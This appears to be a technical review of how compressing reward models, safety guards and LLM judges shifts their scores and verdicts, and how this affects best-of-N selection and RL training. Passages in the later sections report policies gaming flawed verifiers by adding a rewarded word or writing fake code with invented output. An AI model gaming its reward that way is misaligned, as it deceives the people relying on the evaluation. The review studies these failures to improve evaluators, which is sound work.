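The Bradley-Terry formula converts a reward model's score margin between two responses into a preference probability. Compression can change this probability without reversing any preference. For example, halving every margin turns an 88 percent preference into a 73 percent one. *SWE-RM* (2025) explains that this can matter in training because, when the reward is supposed to be a probability of success, systematic overconfidence directly affects the policy's updates.

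Uncompressed reward models also differ greatly in calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an expected calibration error on RewardBench of 26.7 percent for a 32-billion-parameter baseline and 5.2 percent for its best reward model. Calibration also depends on the texts being scored. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus et al., 2023) reports that unfamiliar responses affected a reward model more than unfamiliar prompts did. According to *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), reward models that grade reasoning step by step tend to overestimate the chance of success when a weaker model wrote the steps. So a threshold fitted on one policy's responses may be wrong for another's even without compression.

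### Calibration before and after quantization

*When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) tested language models from four families after rounding them to 4 bits with GPTQ. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, the average probability of the correct ending fell from 56.8 to 53.7 percent in LLaMA-7B, and by 0.6 to 1.4 points in three other models of similar size. LLaMA's calibration error on that test rose by about 4 points, from 37.8 percent. In other cases calibration error sometimes fell, for example by 3.5 points for the smallest OPT model on a set of yes-or-no questions. Confidence changed most where the original model had been unsure, which fits the link between narrow margins and flipped choices.

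A larger comparison had similarly uneven results. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on nine datasets in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*. They compared six 4-bit variants. Depending on the variant, ECE got worse in 58 to 67 percent of the 72 model-dataset pairs, and accuracy got worse in 76 to 85 percent. Chance alone would make calibration worse in about half of the pairs, so 58 percent is weak evidence of a systematic effect.

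One of their tests resembles a guard model's task, because the model must decide whether a passage answers a question. With Wikipedia text as calibration data, GPTQ models agreed with their originals in only 74 percent of cases, and the share of "answerable" verdicts changed by an average of 23 percentage points. Choosing three quarters of the calibration texts from cases where the original model had low confidence raised agreement to 85 percent and reduced the average change to 10 points. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, accounts for most of the remaining change. Without it the average was 0.9 points, which implies that its share changed by more than 70 points.

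Yang and colleagues also tried to repair the scores after quantization. On six multiple-choice datasets, temperature scaling left agreement with the original model at 82 percent, because it doesn't change which answer scores highest. More flexible methods raised accuracy from 68 to about 70 percent but lowered agreement to 77 to 78 percent. Recalibrating a compressed evaluator against correct labels can therefore move it further from the reference evaluator, which may be acceptable if the labels are better than the reference.

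*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) found mostly minor changes in calibration across five models at 4 and 8 bits, with no consistent direction. But on a dataset of toxic comments, the task closest to a guard's, 4-bit Llama-2-7B lost 14 percent in accuracy and 13 percent in average confidence. When accuracy and confidence fall together, the gap between them can stay small while the model makes many more mistakes. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) also reports that quantization improved calibration in some vision-language models and worsened it in others, so a team can't predict which will happen to its own evaluator.

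### The Qwen3Guard case

Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B is a guard model that labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, and can check a response while another model is still writing it. İSKİ, Istanbul's water and sewerage authority, compressed it from 8.05 to 2.67 GB so it could share a GPU with a chat model. The documentation for İSKİ's version compares two 4-bit formats, NF4 and FP4, which space their allowed values differently.

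On 24 scenarios in English and Turkish, the original and the FP4 version made no mistakes. The NF4 version made one, labelling a Turkish jailbreak "Controversial" instead of "Unsafe". The error recurred in all three NF4 configurations İSKİ tried, but these round the weights in nearly the same way, so they are closer to one observation than to three. İSKİ cautions that a gap of one item is not enough evidence on its own, and recommends FP4 for this model without claiming it is better in general.

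İSKİ also ran the original and the FP4 version on the same 200 items from BeaverTails, a set of labelled conversations. The percentages imply that FP4 caught 99 of 126 harmful items and the original caught 97, with 10 false alarms each. İSKİ treats the difference as noise. It did not run NF4 on these items, so the evidence against NF4 comes only from the 24 scenarios.

Whether the downgrade matters depends on the blocking rule. A system that blocks only "Unsafe" would let the jailbreak through. İSKİ suggests adding the probabilities of "Unsafe" and "Controversial" and flagging a text when the sum reaches a threshold. With NF4, "Controversial" was the most likely of the three labels, so its probability was at least one third, and a threshold of 0.30 would still have caught the jailbreak.

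Lower thresholds have a drawback, which İSKİ measured for the FP4 version on 1,000 BeaverTails items. The counts for the three thresholds below are calculated from its percentages.

| Rule | Harmful items caught (of 571) | Harmless items flagged (of 429) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely label | 455 (79.7%) | 44 (10.3%) | 84.0% |
| Sum at least 0.40 | 484 (84.8%) | 78 (18.2%) | 83.5% |
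| Sum at least 0.30 | 493 (86.3%) | 83 (19.3%) | 83.9% |
| Sum at least 0.20 | 502 (87.9%) | 96 (22.4%) | 83.5% |

İSKİ lists about 16 percent false positives at a threshold of 0.40, but its accuracy and recall figures imply 18 percent. Going from the default rule to a threshold of 0.30 catches 38 more harmful items and flags 39 more harmless ones. Accuracy hardly changes, although false positives nearly double. A shift in the guard's scores would have the same kind of effect as changing the threshold. The 4-bit Llama Guard 4 may be an example, since it caught fewer harmful texts and raised fewer false positives.

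İSKİ predicts fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than on BeaverTails, because the harmless BeaverTails items are unusually difficult. It gives no such table for the uncompressed guard, so we can't tell from these results whether compression moved the best threshold.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Compression can also spoil statistics that correct for a judge's errors. Suppose a team wants to know what share of a model's responses are good. The share that the judge accepts, p, is biased because the judge makes mistakes. If the judge accepts a share q₁ of good responses and rejects a share q₀ of bad ones, both measured on a human-labelled sample, the Rogan-Gladen estimator corrects the result:

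estimated share = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

Suppose that 60 percent of responses are good, and that the uncompressed judge has q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.80. It accepts 62 percent of responses, and the formula corrects this to 60 percent. Compression makes the judge stricter, with q₁ = 0.83 and q₀ = 0.85, so it accepts 55.8 percent. With the old error rates, the formula gives 51 percent, which is further from the true 60 percent than the uncorrected 55.8 percent. With the new rates, it gives 60 percent again.

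The formula divides any mismatch by J, so the same mismatch causes a larger error when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that comparisons between two models are especially easy to get wrong. On biology questions, two judges had a J of 0.09 and 0.18 when grading answers from Gemma 3 12B, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Applying one set of error rates to both models produced a confident estimate of the difference with the wrong sign.

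A compressed judge could cause the same failure if its error rates changed more on one model's responses than on the other's, though Fiedler did not study compression. A team can avoid this by remeasuring the compressed judge's error rates on human-labelled responses from each model. It can reuse existing labels, because compressing the judge doesn't change which responses are good.

### What a new threshold can repair

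Fitting a new threshold fully repairs a uniform shift, as in the worked example, where 0.27 replaced 0.5. It can't undo random errors that change how the texts rank, though it may find a better balance between misses and false alarms.

A shift that affects only one slice of the data is harder to repair. Suppose compression lowers the log-odds by 1 for Turkish messages and leaves all others unchanged. Lowering the threshold to 0.27 would restore the original decisions in Turkish. But if that threshold applied to every message, and the other messages resembled the 100 texts in the example, false alarms among them would rise from 10 to 22 of the 58 harmless texts. If the threshold stayed at 0.5, the evaluator would miss harmful Turkish messages that it caught before compression. A separate threshold for Turkish would solve the problem if the system can identify the language and the team has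 enough labelled Turkish examples to fit the threshold.

It is unclear how often compression changes confidence differently for different types of question. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at about 5 bits. For each subject, Cacioli measured how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With compression, the score rose from 0.68 to 0.71 on arts questions and fell from 0.67 to 0.63 on geography questions. There were only 581 geography questions, so the drop could be due to chance.

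Engineers can set some cut-offs without labels. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a method for search models that runs the original and quantized versions on unlabelled inputs and measures how much the gaps between scores change. It sets a cut-off that only a chosen share of those changes, say 5 percent, exceed. The system uses the compressed model's top result only when its lead is at least as large as the cut-off. A guard could similarly send texts that score close to its threshold to the uncompressed version. The method guarantees the 5 percent limit only across all inputs combined, and only if new inputs resemble those used to set the cut-off. If one kind of input makes up 2 percent of traffic, its score gaps could change by more than the cut-off every time without breaking that limit.

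## How much of the change is compression and how much is ordinary numerical noise?

Compression causes most of the changed verdicts at 4 bits, but at 8 bits ordinary numerical noise can change nearly as many as compression does. Even an uncompressed evaluator gives some different verdicts when engineers change the software, the hardware or the batch size (how many texts the model processes at once). The flip rate from such changes alone is the noise floor. In models that choose between fixed options, the noise floor was at most about 1 percent, while 8-bit versions changed 1 to 2 percent of choices and 4-bit versions 3.5 to 6 percent. No published study appears to report both figures for a reward model, so the comparison again relies mostly on other models.

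### Why an unchanged model changes its verdicts

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In BF16, the allowed values between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Software for running language models chooses the order for speed, and may choose a different one for another batch size or GPU.

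*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured the effect of batch size on 32,640 token predictions by a small Qwen2.5 model. Processing 32 texts at a time instead of one changed no predictions in 32-bit arithmetic, 45 in FP16 and 320, or 1 percent, in BF16. FP16 keeps three more significant bits than BF16, so its rounding steps are eight times finer, and the disturbance was eight times smaller. The original 16-bit model that compression studies use as a reference is therefore noisy too.

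Text classifiers are closer to guard models. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 of them and analysed the 158 that did clearly better than guessing. Running the same text in the same set-up always gave identical scores. Changing the batch size altered no labels in 32-bit arithmetic. In BF16 it moved predicted probabilities by as much as 56.7 percentage points, though the labels that changed were mostly for predictions already near the decision boundary.

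Padding, the filler tokens that software adds to make all the texts in a batch equally long, had a larger effect than rounding noise. In classifiers based on GPT-2, a different amount of padding changed about one label in five, because the extra tokens gave every real word a new position number. This input preparation fault changed confident labels as well as close ones. Rounding noise changed labels only near ties, so a label that flips despite a wide margin points to a fault or to compression.

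### Reward models and batch size

Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, an older post, shows both kinds of problem in actual reward models. After a user reported that a model's accuracy depended on the batch size, the post tested several models on 985 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The Beaver cost model in the table scores how harmful a response is.

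| Reward model | Average margin | Accuracy, batch of 1 | Batch of 5 | Batch of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong model | 2.64 | 76.4% | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.82 | 59.0% | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| Beaver cost model | −0.16 | 45.2% | 45.6% | 46.1% |
| Beaver, wrong prompt format, before fixes | −0.09 | 43.1% | 47.7% | – |
| Beaver, wrong prompt format, after fixes | −0.09 | 46.6% | 46.7% | 46.5% |

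The fixes stopped the software from cutting off long texts and moved the padding to the left. After the fixes, the Beaver model's accuracy in the wrong format varied by 1.4 points across five batch sizes. Before, it had varied by 4.6 points between just two, so most of the original swing came from input faults. A DeBERTa reward model had a more obvious fault. It gave five copies of the same text scores ranging from −1.98 to −2.74.

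The author expected an unavoidable error of 1 to 3 percent on most results. If a compressed reward model scores 1 point lower than the original, a different batch size alone could explain the drop. The strong model got 753 pairs right with a batch size of 1 and 764 with a batch size of 20. More than 11 judgments may have flipped, since flips in opposite directions cancel out in the total.

The author also suggested that better reward models have wider margins and so suffer less from noise. That suggestion agrees with the flip formula, but these results don't confirm the suggestion. The model with an average margin of 2.64 moved by 1.1 points, and the model with an average margin of 0.82 moved by 1.0. An average margin gives little information about how many pairs are close calls.

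### Noise and compression on the same decisions

In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured the effects of noise and compression on the same 2,400 decisions. They used two models, Clef-flash and Clef, that choose one option from a fixed list, much as a guard model does. The table shows how many decisions changed. llama.cpp and vLLM are programs for running language models, and Q8_0 and Q4_K_M are llama.cpp's 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

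| What changed | Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) | Clef (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, 16-bit, llama.cpp | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, 16-bit, vLLM | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, FP8, vLLM | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, NVFP4 (4-bit), vLLM | 20 | 22 |
| Different software, 16-bit | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Different GPU routine for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| 16-bit to Q8_0 | 21 | 25 |
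| 16-bit to FP8 | 51 | 39 |
| 16-bit to Q4_K_M | 139 | 84 |
| 16-bit to NVFP4 | 139 | 136 |

The 4-bit versions changed 3.8 to 7 times as many decisions as the largest source of noise, and FP8 changed 1.8 to 2.6 times as many. Q8_0 changed only slightly more than the noisiest restart, and some teams already accept about that much change when they restart a server. The Q8_0 changes are still a real effect of quantization, because llama.cpp reproduced its own results exactly after a restart.

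Blagojevich and Sunderland predicted that the effect of FP8 would be indistinguishable from restart noise, and that changing the software would flip at least as many decisions as 8-bit quantization. Both predictions failed on Clef-flash, and again when they repeated the tests on Clef.

The NVFP4 version of Clef was started three times. Pairs of these runs differed on 4, 22 and 22 decisions, so a single repeat could have understated the noise more than fivefold. The three runs differed from the 16-bit original on 137, 139 and 137 decisions. Restarting therefore changed a few close decisions but hardly affected the total number that differed from the original.

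In a much larger test, the effect of 8-bit quantization was closer to that of other routine changes. *Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026) compared 8-bit versions of three models with their 16-bit originals on 307,900 decisions. Quantization changed between 0.81 and 1.08 percent of the top choices, with almost no net effect on accuracy. In the 2-billion-parameter model, 1,105 answers went from right to wrong and 1,101 from wrong to right. Merging a LoRA adapter, which adds the separately trained matrices into the main weights, changed 0.45 to 0.68 percent of the top choices. That is more than half the effect of quantization, even though merging would change nothing in exact arithmetic.

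The 8-bit models also ran on different software from the originals, which probably accounts for some of their flips. Yan and Guo tested the effects of software and precision separately on 1,200 decisions by their 4-billion-parameter model. Changing only the software altered 10 choices, and changing only the precision also altered 10. With such small counts, one true rate could easily be twice the other, so these results don't contradict the smaller software effect in the Clef models.

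Noise is greater when a model writes out its answers. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 benchmark questions, some of which required written answers. Repeating the run with no changes flipped 1.3 percent of answers between right and wrong. Changing the software, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU flipped 2.4 to 2.8 percent. Rounding only the weights to 8 bits flipped 4.5 percent, rounding the activations as well flipped 7.5 to 8.7 percent, and rounding the weights to 4 bits flipped 12.6 percent.

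A large effect can also come from something other than compression. The accuracy of a 4-bit Llama-3.3-70B fell from 57 to 18 percent in vLLM. The drop was much smaller when Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the same model in other software, which suggests a bug in vLLM.

### Judges that disagree with themselves

Judge models often choose their words partly at random, which also makes their verdicts vary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13 to 14 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. With the temperature set to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness, the figures were 2.8 and 7.9 percent. The order of the two answers varied between trials, so position effects probably account for some of the variation.

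Comparing a judge before and after compression usually means comparing two single runs, which disagree with each other more often than either departs from the majority verdict. If 8 percent of verdicts on a question go against the majority, two runs disagree about 15 percent of the time (2 × 0.08 × 0.92), which is more than the share of answers that 4-bit GPTQ changed in Llama2-7b chat. At temperature 1, instability averaged 2.9 percent on about half the questions and 23.6 percent on the rest.

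Other judges are more repeatable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 16 judges repeat their verdicts at temperature zero. Reliability averaged 0.943 on the MT-Bench comparisons and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench, where 1 means perfect repeatability. Qwen 3 8B reached 0.992 on MT-Bench, but the share of its verdicts favouring the first answer was 19 percentage points from an even split. A compressed judge could likewise repeat the same mistakes every time, so low noise is not evidence that its verdicts are right.

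Repeating a run on the same hardware also does not measure the effect of changing the hardware. *Aynaz* (2026) describes a judge that grades an app's explanations of words. Three runs in the same set-up gave identical verdicts on 120 cases. After the developers moved the judge's server from two GPUs to one, 24 of 131 verdicts changed in some respect, although the app's answers were identical. Most of these changes moved the overall score by at most one point, and only two reversed the verdict on whether the app had chosen the right sense of the word. Teams often compress a judge to fit it on fewer GPUs, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of compression with the effect of the hardware change.

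Users of hosted judges can't control the hardware. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) lists likely causes of varying verdicts at temperature zero, including changing batch sizes and providers spreading requests across different machines, but does not establish which matters most.

### Comparing with another compressed copy

A second compressed copy can serve as a different kind of control. In *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 4-bit AI agents on simulated customer-service tasks. At the first decision where an agent and its 16-bit original differed in their use of tools, they substituted the original's action and let the 4-bit agent finish. This changed 15.5 to 20.9 percent of outcomes, with about as many tasks newly failing as newly succeeding.

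Substituting an action from a second 4-bit copy, made with a different sample of the calibration data, changed about as many outcomes. Numerical noise can't explain this, because the software gave identical results for identical inputs. The outcomes were sensitive to small changes in general, so a changed outcome alone didn't show that the agent needed more bits.

Running such a test on an evaluator would show how much its verdicts depend on the details of rounding, as the pandas experiment did for a chat model. It would not measure the noise floor, because both copies are compressed and the verdicts of both may differ from the original's.

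The 16-bit version is also not always the right reference. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested whether language models use knowledge of later events when they forecast from old economic data. One measure is how much revealing the date widens the gap in pessimism between crisis months and calm ones. For Qwen3.6-27B, the gap widened by 19.3 points in FP8, the reference version, and by 17.2 points in the 4-bit version, but by only 5.6 points in the 16-bit version (95 percent interval −2.3 to 13.4).

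The 16-bit results varied a lot between repeats, and two other measures stayed stable, so Jia treats this as borderline evidence. The test also didn't involve an evaluator. Even so, a team that has validated an evaluator in FP8 should use that version as its reference, and check a move to 16 bits as carefully as a move to 4 bits.

### When flips count as a compression effect

Flips count as an effect of compression if they are more frequent than the noise floor on the same cases, or if they lean in one direction. Kübler and colleagues provide an exact test for a lean towards wrong answers. Suppose b answers went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right. If compression has not changed the model's accuracy, b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin, so the test calculates

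p = P(X ≥ b), where X ~ Binomial(b + c, ½).

Comparing how many answers become wrong with how many become right can detect even a small effect of compression. An 8-bit key-value cache lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by only 0.8 points, but the published rates imply about 1,240 newly wrong answers and 1,040 newly right ones, an imbalance that is unlikely to be noise (p = 0.00002). An FP8 version of the model flipped almost as many answers (8.7 percent, compared with 9.0 percent for the cache), but equally in both directions.

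The same calculation can test whether a compressed guard leans towards "safe" labels, without knowing the correct ones. But if the guard labels most texts safe, even unbiased errors could change more verdicts from "safe" to "unsafe" than the reverse. A fair test would compare the observed lean with the lean that noise alone produces.

Kübler and colleagues prefer the direction test to counting flips, because harmless changes also cause flips. Blagojevich and Sunderland count every flip, because each is a changed decision for someone. Which measure matters more depends on the evaluator's job. The Q4_K_M version of Clef changed 1,000 of 31,275 decisions, more than six times as many as the largest noise source changed on that set, but 436 got worse and 430 got better. Changes that nearly cancel out matter little for a benchmark total, but they matter a good deal for a guard or a training reward.

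At 4 bits, the changes are generally larger than numerical noise and lean in one direction. In all four 4-bit versions of the Clef models, the changes exceeded every source of noise. Three of the four leaned towards wrong answers, as did all three 4-bit models that Kübler and colleagues tested. Among evaluators, the 4-bit Llama Guard 4 leaned towards missing harmful texts, although Red Hat AI did not measure how much the model's results vary from noise alone.

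The evidence at 8 bits is mixed. The changes from FP8 exceeded the noise floor in both Clef models, but they leaned clearly towards wrong answers only in the smaller one. The changes from Q8_0 stayed close to the noise floor and didn't clearly lean either way. In Llama-3.3-70B, 8-bit weights and activations flipped only 4.2 percent of answers, but those flips leaned strongly towards wrong answers. An 8-bit evaluator therefore needs its own test.

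Rare slices are harder to test at any precision. A slice with many close calls has both a higher noise floor and more flips from compression, so the overall floor is the wrong comparison. The direction test also needs at least five flips to reach the usual 5 percent level, because five flips that all go the wrong way give p = 0.03, while four give 0.06.

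## What happens when a policy is trained or filtered with a compressed evaluator?

Random errors in an evaluator's verdicts usually slow training a little, but they can undo much of the benefit of best-of-N selection. If compression makes the evaluator consistently overrate some feature of a response, selection favours that feature and training teaches the policy to produce it more often. No published experiment appears to compare training a policy with a reward model to training it with that model's compressed copy, so the evidence comes from experiments that corrupted a reward on purpose, reward models of different sizes, and runs that lowered the precision of the whole training process.

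### Why the flip rate is a poor guide to the damage

The flip rate can overstate the damage from compression, because some flips have little or no effect. If the reference evaluator scores two responses 1.02 and 1.00, choosing the wrong one lowers the reference score by only 0.02. In best-of-N selection, many flips change nothing, because swapping the 20th and 21st of 32 responses doesn't affect which one is selected.

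Accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench can understate the damage from compression. In use, an evaluator compares responses that a single policy wrote to the same prompt. These are often much more alike than the benchmark's pairs, so more of the comparisons are between responses of nearly equal quality.

GRPO can magnify small errors because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose eight responses are equally good and compression adds errors of about 0.05 to their scores. After the division, those errors affect the policy as much as real differences of about 1 would in another group.

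### Best-of-N selects for errors

Suppose a policy writes N responses whose reference scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Compression adds an independent normal error to each score, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Any error that all N responses share cancels out, so σ covers only what differs between them. Measured from their average, the compressed scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + σ²), and the highest of them averages

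M_N × √(s² + σ²),

where M_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal values. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral, which for the maximum is M_N = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx, with φ as the normal density. A table from the University of Washington lists 1.03 for N = 4. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, provide a formula that gives 2.07 for N = 32.

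A high compressed score is partly quality and partly lucky error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that with normal errors the two parts are proportional to their variances. On average, then, the winner has

error = M_N × σ² / √(s² + σ²)

reference score = M_N × s² / √(s² + σ²).

With s = 1 and σ = 0.3, unless the row says otherwise, the results are:

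| | N = 4 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's average error | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Winner's average reference score | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| The same when the reference evaluator chooses | 1.03 | 2.07 |
| Winner's average error if all responses are equally good (s = 0) | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The errors average zero across all the responses, but the winner's error tends to be positive because a positive error helps a response win. Selection loses only 4 percent of its benefit in this example, although the same errors would reverse the ranking of 9 percent of randomly chosen pairs. The loss rises to 29 percent if the responses are closer in quality, with s at 0.3. If the reference evaluator scores all the responses equally, selection loses nothing by that measure, but the errors alone decide which response wins.

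Errors that favour one kind of response are more worrying. Suppose half of a policy's responses include a safety warning, and reference scores are distributed the same way with and without one. Compression adds 0.3 to the score of every response without a warning. The reference evaluator would pick a response without a warning half the time. The compressed one does so about 58 percent of the time when choosing from N = 4 responses and 65 percent from N = 32. If developers retrain the policy to imitate the chosen responses and repeat the process with N = 32, the share reaches about 78 percent after the second round and 87 percent after the third, assuming the spread of scores stays the same.

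The size of N also affects which errors matter. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that about half of the winners come from the top 1 percent of the policy's responses when N = 64, but only 4 percent do when N = 4. When N is large, a fault confined to that top 1 percent could therefore determine much of what users see while hardly affecting average accuracy.

Gui and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, adding candidates never lowers the expected quality of the chosen response. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, that quality can eventually fall back to that of a random response as candidates are added. It can fall even lower if bad responses have the largest errors. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes choosing more cautiously when the distribution of rewards has heavy tails.

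In practice such failures seem uncommon. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on public sets of responses from four policies and found a few failures, all in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics, accuracy with one reward model fell by 6 points between N = 4 and N = 256, but only when they hid the question from the reward model. None of these reward models was a compressed copy. The flips in the quantized diffusion language models described earlier fitted a normal curve well, which is mildly reassuring, but a good overall fit doesn't rule out rare large errors.

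### The same errors in selection and in training

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) compares selection and training directly. The evaluator was a program that checks answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Hou degraded it by inverting a fixed share of its verdicts, or by having it check only the format of the answer. For the selection test, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 questions. For the training test, Hou trained the same model with GRPO for 80 steps and measured its accuracy with the undegraded checker.

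| Verifier | Best-of-32 accuracy | Benefit kept in selection | Benefit kept in training (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| 30% flipped | 28.7% | 14% | 61% and 83% |
| 50% flipped | 21.1% | almost none | – |
| Checks only the format | 21.3% | almost none | 30% and 16% |

Without selection, the model got 20.9 percent of questions right. Choosing its most common answer, which needs no verifier, raised that to 45.5 percent, well above the result with 30 percent flips. The training figures for 30 percent flips come from a different set of questions and were measured at step 60. At that step, a run with 10 percent flips had kept 99 percent of the benefit.

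Hou injected these flips; compression did not cause them. The experiment therefore shows how selection and training respond to a known error rate, but it did not measure how often a compressed evaluator errs.

Selection gets worse because hard questions have few right answers. Suppose 1 of 32 answers is right. The correct checker always finds it. If 10 percent of its verdicts are flipped, the checker also accepts about 3 of the 31 wrong answers and sometimes rejects the right one, so a random choice among the accepted answers is right 27 percent of the time. With 30 percent flipped, that choice is right 7 percent of the time.

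Training does better because it averages over many answers. If 10 percent of rewards are flipped, a right answer earns 0.9 on average instead of 1, and a wrong one earns 0.1 instead of 0. Right answers still earn more, so the policy moves in the right direction on average. Subtracting the group's average removes the extra 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fully make up for the smaller gap between right and wrong answers, as Hou argues it does, because the flips also widen the spread of rewards. When a fifth of the answers are right, the normalised gap in a large group falls to 73 percent of its original size. However, the Adam optimizer adapts its steps to the scale of the gradient, which offsets a uniform reduction but leaves the updates noisier.

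A compressed reward model with the same flip rate as Hou's would probably do less harm in selection, because rounding mostly flips close calls, while Hou's flips affected clear cases just as often. In training, the compressed model could do more harm, because it is likely to make similar errors on similar texts, giving the policy a pattern to learn. Hou used a hash of the answer's text to decide which verdicts to flip, so rewording an answer gave it an unrelated error and the policy had no such pattern.

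Hou trained with the correct checker only once, so some of the difference between runs may be luck. The selection and training tests also used different questions. But the gap between 57 percent and the two training results is large enough that the ordering is probably right.

### Errors that a policy can learn

The verifier that checked only the format made systematic errors. The policy trained with it learned to use the right format in 97 percent of its answers, but its accuracy rose to only 22–26 percent, compared with 44 percent after training with the correct checker.

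Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested a range of such patterns on arithmetic problems. They call errors random if all right answers are equally likely to be rejected and all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. Errors are systematic if they also depend on something in the question or the answer, such as a keyword. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Wrongly rejecting right answers in a particular format had the same effect, since the policy learned to avoid the format.

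Wrongly accepting bad answers did more harm. When the verifier also accepted nearly right answers, the policy soon earned a reward on almost every attempt, so by about step 50 it had little left to learn from and its accuracy stopped improving. In another test, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with it and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the policy wrote imitation code and made up the output. Final accuracy was 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python", compared with 85.6 percent with a correct verifier, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026).

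The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Training can collapse even if the policy rarely uses the rewarded word at first, because the policy learns to use that word more. In one comparison, a verifier with errors on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while a version with errors on both sides, and so more errors in total, only stopped progress early.

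A test set of ordinary responses could miss the same problem in a compressed evaluator. If compression raises the score of a phrase that the policy seldom uses, few test pairs will contain that phrase. The damage would probably be milder than in these experiments, because Egashira and colleagues gave the full reward for a single word, whereas a reward model with a shift of 0.3 still scores better responses higher on average. The policy would more likely give good answers but with an unwanted habit.

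Gupta and Joshi also conclude that the pattern of errors generally matters more than their rate, but their review shows that random errors can still do harm. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40 percent of questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30 percent. In El Mansouri's experiments, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model, though part of the drop may come from an unusual training set-up. A team can't assume that a policy will tolerate random errors just because another one did.

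Smaller evaluators tend to make particular kinds of error. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) distilled verifiers with about 1 billion parameters or fewer from larger models and used them to choose among 64 solutions to mathematics problems. The distilled verifiers still missed many calculation errors. When the researchers first ran code to filter out solutions with wrong calculations, a 1-billion-parameter verifier outperformed an 8-billion-parameter verifier without the filter. The filter helped most in areas such as algebra and number theory, but results in geometry got worse.

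In Plesner's experiments, a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter verifier reached a best reward of 0.704, against 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Kang and Plesner both compared large models with small ones that were trained separately, so their results are more relevant to replacing an evaluator with a smaller one than to rounding its weights.

An evaluator can also get worse as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that detected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a strong one. A flip rate measured on the starting policy's responses may therefore not hold later in training.

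### Over-optimization

Even an uncompressed reward model becomes a poor measure of quality if a policy is optimized against it for too long, a problem called over-optimization. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for human judges. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to match its preferences, then optimized policies against these smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the 6-billion-parameter model's score rose and then fell.

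For best-of-N, the large model's score R followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

KL measures how far selection moves the responses from the policy's normal output. It is 0.64 for N = 4 and 2.50 for N = 32. The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the term βd becomes β log d.

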